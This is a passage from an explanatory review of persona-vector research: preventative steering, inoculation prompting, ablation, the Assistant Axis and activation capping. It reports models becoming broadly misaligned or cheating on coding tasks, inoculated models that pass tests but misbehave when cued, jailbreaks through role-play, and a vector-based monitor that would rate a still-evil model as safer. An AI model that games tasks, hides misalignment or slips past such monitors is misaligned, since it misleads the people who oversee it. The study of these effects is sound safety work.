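In *Shifting the Gradient* (April 2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues studied the gradient at a model's activations, which shows the direction training pushes them. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a "heavy" dataset of intensely evil answers and measured whether the push was along the evil vector or against it.

Without steering, training pushed the model along the evil vector, with an average alignment of 0.0122 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the vector added at a coefficient of 2, the alignment fell to −0.0214, so training was now pushing the model away from evil. If steering only relieved the pressure toward evil, the alignment would have gone to about zero. The finished model's projection onto the evil vector was lower than the original model's, just as (−2, −3) lies below (1, 1) in the invented example.

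The model's error on the training data fits this account. If *L* is the error and the sum runs over the tokens *t*, then

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_t \left\langle \nabla_{h_t} L,\; v \right\rangle$$

The left side is the change in error as the steering gets stronger. The right side adds up how far the gradient points along the vector, and a negative sum means that training is pushing the model towards the trait. When the sum is negative, a little steering reduces the error, because the vector supplies something the model needs to fit the data. The error is lowest when the vector supplies just enough of it. With stronger steering, the error rises again and training pushes the model away from the trait.

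Grant and colleagues found the lowest error at a steering coefficient of 0.75. Anthropic's explanation covers what happens up to that point, but most of the protection comes at higher coefficients. The evil score after training fell from 91.7 without steering to 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9.

Grant and colleagues found further evidence by changing the gradient directly. In shorter runs without steering, reversing the part of the gradient that pushed towards evil cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Deleting that part only lowered the score to 89.6, presumably because the model could learn the trait by other routes. When they deleted the same part during preventative steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90. They therefore describe the reversal as one effect of the method, not a complete account of it.

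The choice of vector also matters. A random vector of the same length barely protected the model, which is evidence against the idea that the model just learns to be evil whenever something unusual is present. The sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4 even at a coefficient of 5, although the evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. Measurements of the gradient before training had predicted both results. They were less reliable for hallucination, where the gradient reversed strongly on Qwen2.5-7B but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

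These findings are also relevant to the dispute over the "most forbidden technique". At a coefficient of 2, the finished model still gave fairly evil answers, with an average score of 33.3, but it measured lower on the evil vector than the original model did. A monitor using that vector would rank the finished model as safer, which supports the worry about checking a model with the vector used to train it.

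To measure how much the defence interferes with harmless learning, Grant and colleagues put all the evil answers into capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would keep the model from learning to be evil while still letting it learn to write in capitals.

| Defence during finetuning | Evil score (0–100) | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
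| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation prompting, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Neither method was very selective. Steering that removed most of the evil also removed most of the capitals. Kaczér and colleagues saw no such loss on harmless tasks, so it may occur mainly when the same examples contain both the useful lesson and the bad trait.

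### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering, but it adds the trait during training with a prompt instead of a vector. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each training example and left it out after training. Models finetuned this way on insecure code still learned to write insecure code but showed far less general misalignment. In a simpler test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

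Tan and colleagues offer an explanation close to Anthropic's, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole. Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation better for inoculation prompting than for preventative steering. Inoculation prompts lowered the error on the evil data and brought training's push along the evil vector to roughly zero, without reversing it much. In a model that was already evil, preventative steering at a coefficient of 9 lowered the evil score by 88.4 points, while no set of inoculation prompts lowered it by more than 1.6.

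A prompt has the practical advantage of requiring no access to the model's activations. Companies have already used this method at scale, and Riché and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced misalignment from reinforcement learning in a production setting by 75–90%. Prompting also didn't impede Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning run. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it did better than a newer alternative on questions similar to the training data and about equally well on others.

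The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that it may only hide the trait. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Jan Dubiński, Owain Evans and colleagues found that models trained this way could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues. Riché and colleagues triggered the trait with prompts that merely resembled the original instruction, including its negation, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". A more selective variant in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduces this leakage, but users can still get the bad behaviour by asking for it.

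Preventative steering uses a vector instead of a prompt, so there is no sentence for a user to repeat, which might make it safer in this respect. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, a forum post, reports that when the inoculation prompt is put back, models are less sycophantic after preventative steering than after inoculation prompting. But steered models are also sensitive to context. When Grant and colleagues replaced the system prompt used in training with a different one, their steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8. Much of the evil that remained after steering therefore depended on the training prompt, and a test with another prompt would have missed it.

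### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation finetuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, can also prevent misalignment, though it appears to do the opposite of preventative steering. During finetuning, it removes the directions associated with an unwanted concept from the model's activations, so the model can't use them to fit the data.

Chen and colleagues suggested that the two methods might sometimes be the same. Removing a direction sets the projection along it to zero, and an ordinary model's projection on the evil vector may start below zero. If it starts at −2, removing the direction has the same immediate effect as adding two units of the evil vector.

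In a forum discussion, a reader agreed that this was possible and asked whether ablation really moved the activations towards misalignment. One of the researchers behind the method replied with a new experiment that separated its two effects: ablation changes the activations, and it also blocks the training signal through the removed directions. On one of their two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method, which fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion. On the other model, changing only the activations had no effect, and blocking only the training signal recovered most of the benefit.

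That second result seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the signal along the evil vector made no difference. This may be because the two groups used different directions. Casademunt and colleagues compared models before and after finetuning to find the directions that training would change, while Grant and colleagues deleted a single vector extracted from prompts. The reader in the forum tentatively suggested adding the vector if a model already contains the machinery that turns a direction into bad behaviour, as seems to be the case in emergent misalignment. If it doesn't, the reader suggested holding the direction at its average value, which might make that machinery harder to learn.

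## Is a character trait a single direction, and what has later research built on the idea?

A persona vector represents a trait as a single direction, so adding more of the vector should produce more of the trait. Chen and colleagues did not claim that all of character works this way, and they left open how many dimensions persona space has. In their LessWrong summary of Anthropic's research, they asked whether there is a natural "persona basis", a set of directions that combine to give every character, and whether traits with similar vectors tend to appear together.

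*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026), which Jack Lindsey also co-wrote, adapted Chen's method to whole characters and estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences between them. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers, and the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that a judge model rated as in character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, which is very few for activations with thousands of entries. A second run with 240 traits instead of roles also found few dimensions.

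The exact count depends on the list of roles and on the 70% cut-off. In ordinary chats, persona directions accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects content and grammar. As for a natural basis, the three models clearly shared only the first direction, which runs from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. Gemma's third direction had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

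### Reading a trait and changing it

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for these traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explained each answer. Frising and Balcells fed these explanations back to the model as character descriptions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

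The directions worked well for detection, cleanly separating adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, even though those adjectives were not used to find them. Steering was less reliable. When the model had to pick five of ten statements that described it, such as "I don't talk a lot", adding the extraversion vector shifted its choices as expected. In open-ended answers, the vector had little influence, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it.

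Part of the explanation may be that Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so its effect could fade over a long answer. Zeng and colleagues add theirs at every step of generation. The regression may also have found a direction that correlates with a trait but does little to produce it.

The direction for a trait can also change with the character a model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, extracts trait vectors under different personas. It reports that a trait such as assertiveness is represented differently under each one, and that these differences affect both steering and detection. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore give a poor reading once the model has slipped into another character, which is when a developer would want a warning. Extracting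 a separate vector for each persona might help, but the monitor would then have to identify which persona was active.

### Inventories and combinations

Zeng and colleagues tested steering with persona vectors on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if its expression score was at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the model did not produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

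| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil, which the model refused to portray |
| Primary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering had the most effect on exaggerated or unwelcome styles. Hyperbole responded most in both models, while traits that companies train for, such as being collaborative or patient, hardly changed. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has done to a model than for controlling it. They also found that a failed extraction does not prove a trait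 is absent, since there was evidence of a usable direction for evil that the standard procedure had missed.

The natural traits are weaker evidence against sliders than they seem, because a trait that already scores 95 has almost no room to rise. Zeng and colleagues also did not systematically try subtracting the vectors. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did test subtraction. It used Chen's pipeline to extract ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits. Adding twice the "dependable" vector barely changed the score, from 93.5 to 92.7, but subtracting the vector once lowered it to 68.9, so the vector did control a trait that was already near its maximum. The "self-interested" score was harder to raise, going from 7.7 to only 20.8 at the highest strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

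Their other results are the best evidence that traits are linear. The "outgoing" score rose steadily with steering strength, from 23.2 at −1 to 45.4 at 0, 85.0 at 1 and 97.7 at 2. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. On PersonalityBench, an existing test of how well a model takes on a personality, steering scored 9.60 and finetuning 9.61. Most of the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, but those for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way, perhaps because the two traits often occur together in text.

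Zeng and colleagues had less success combining vectors when they tried all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below their levels when steered alone. All 40 of those pairs were among the 120 in which both traits were steerable.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Big Five came out of a search for separate dimensions of personality, whereas the list used by Zeng and colleagues includes similar traits such as angry, impolite and sarcastic. Zeng and colleagues also added both vectors at full strength, which may push the model well outside its normal range. Sliders seem to work for some distinct traits over a moderate range, but a developer can't assume that a new pair of traits will combine.

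### Where the directions come from

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. A model at this stage does not follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the story.

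Usable vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Humour developed much more slowly and was barely present by the end. Vectors from early copies of the model could also steer the finished assistant, so these directions existed, at least in some form, before post-training. The researchers saw similar patterns in a second model, Apertus-8B.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they were more than 70 degrees apart. They were still much closer than chance, since two random directions in so large a space are almost always near a right angle. But if two such different vectors can both steer a trait, neither can be the single direction for it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of prompting for a trait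 bring out different sides of it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a small group of directions, called a subspace, instead of a single vector. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once after a system prompt that made the speaker reckless and once after one that made the speaker cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activation reflected who was supposed to be speaking, which avoids a known weakness of comparing two different sets of answers. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport). On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

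Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout finetuning on harmful advice. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment in this model depends on something present before the harmful finetuning. But the model also stopped giving the narrow harmful advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to portray a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after finetuning cut misalignment by only 36%, and it is unclear whether a different mechanism produces the rest. The experiment also does not show that the subspace dates from pretraining, because the model had already been through post-training.

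Whether finetuning draws on such a structure can depend on how the weights change. Full finetuning may change every weight freely. Low-rank finetuning, which is cheaper, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is the original matrix, *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. A rank-1 addition changes the matrix's output along only one direction, and higher ranks allow more directions.

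In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using either low-rank or full finetuning. After low-rank finetuning at rank 32, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full finetuning. In a separate comparison of ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Low-rank finetuning moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona, while full finetuning moved them slightly away. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that when training can change a model only in limited ways, the model reuses a misaligned persona it already has, and that with fewer limits it can learn to write insecure code as a separate skill.

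The pattern has limits. Full finetuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers, and on insecure code the 7B and 14B versions of the model showed no peak at low ranks. Drake and Eberstadt also steered a smaller model away from the persona during full finetuning on the medical data, the reverse of preventative steering, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. This fits the explanation that training compensates for whatever vector researchers add.

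### The Assistant Axis

The first direction in Lu and colleagues' persona space seemed to measure how much a character resembles the default assistant. To capture this directly, they computed the Assistant Axis by taking the model's average activation when it answers as itself and subtracting the average over all the roles it had fully adopted. Persona vectors are also computed by subtracting average activations, but the Assistant Axis compares one character with many others.

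Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was steered this way, told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks tested asked the model to play a harmful character, and without steering they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

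Lu and colleagues also studied gradual, unprompted change, a harder case than the explicit prompts in Chen's monitoring experiment. Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to the assistant, but therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. "Drift" may therefore be more a response to what the user has just said than a build-up over time.

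Models far from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the axis measures distance from the assistant, not badness. The angel and demon personas were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A vector for a particular trait might help tell them apart.

To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

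$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(v^{\top}h - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds three units of *v* to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is already 6, the formula adds nothing. This makes capping gentler than ordinary inference-time steering, which always adds a fixed amount.

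In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, in its own account of the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these measures, so the results might be less favourable on new tests. Capping also helped in simulated conversations. In one, Qwen had begun to encourage a user who believed they were awakening an AI's consciousness, but it answered more cautiously with capping.

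The Assistant Axis takes its extraction method and its focus on monitoring from Chen's paper. It stabilises the model during use, and leaves out preventative steering and the screening of training data.

### The persona selection model and character training

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic proposed a broader theory of why models have characters. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, bad training data is evidence about the assistant's character. Anthropic's post *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude, which became broadly misaligned after researchers trained it to cheat on coding tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the cheating, prevented the wider misalignment,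 presumably because cheating on request is weak evidence of bad character.

This extends the explanation of emergent misalignment that Lindsey gave The Verge in 2025. The theory fits well with the finding that persona vectors from early in training still steer the finished assistant. But it does not depend on Chen's method, and Anthropic's post does not mention persona vectors. The theory would still hold if traits turned out not to be single directions, since a character could have a more complicated representation. Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure whether post-training also gives models goals beyond those of the character. It also expects the trend toward longer post-training to continue, which could make future models less like personas.

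If post-training selects a character, developers have reason to describe the one they want. Character training finetunes a model on examples of the desired personality, which puts the traits in its weights, so no vector is needed during use. *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, describes a "soul document" that explains who Claude should be and why. A researcher extracted long passages of it from Claude in late 2025, and Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained its models on the document.

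Frising and Balcells place steering between this kind of training, which is dependable but expensive, and prompting, which is cheap but easy to override. A developer can change a vector's strength quickly, whereas changing a trained character requires retraining. But a developer can explain in a document when bluntness is kind and when it is not, and a single vector has no obvious way to represent that. Developers can also combine the two approaches by using persona vectors to check whether character training has had side effects.

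No developer is known to have said publicly that it uses persona vectors on a production model. Zeng and colleagues advise against steering with persona vectors in therapy, education, and legal or medical advice unless experts review the system and people oversee it.
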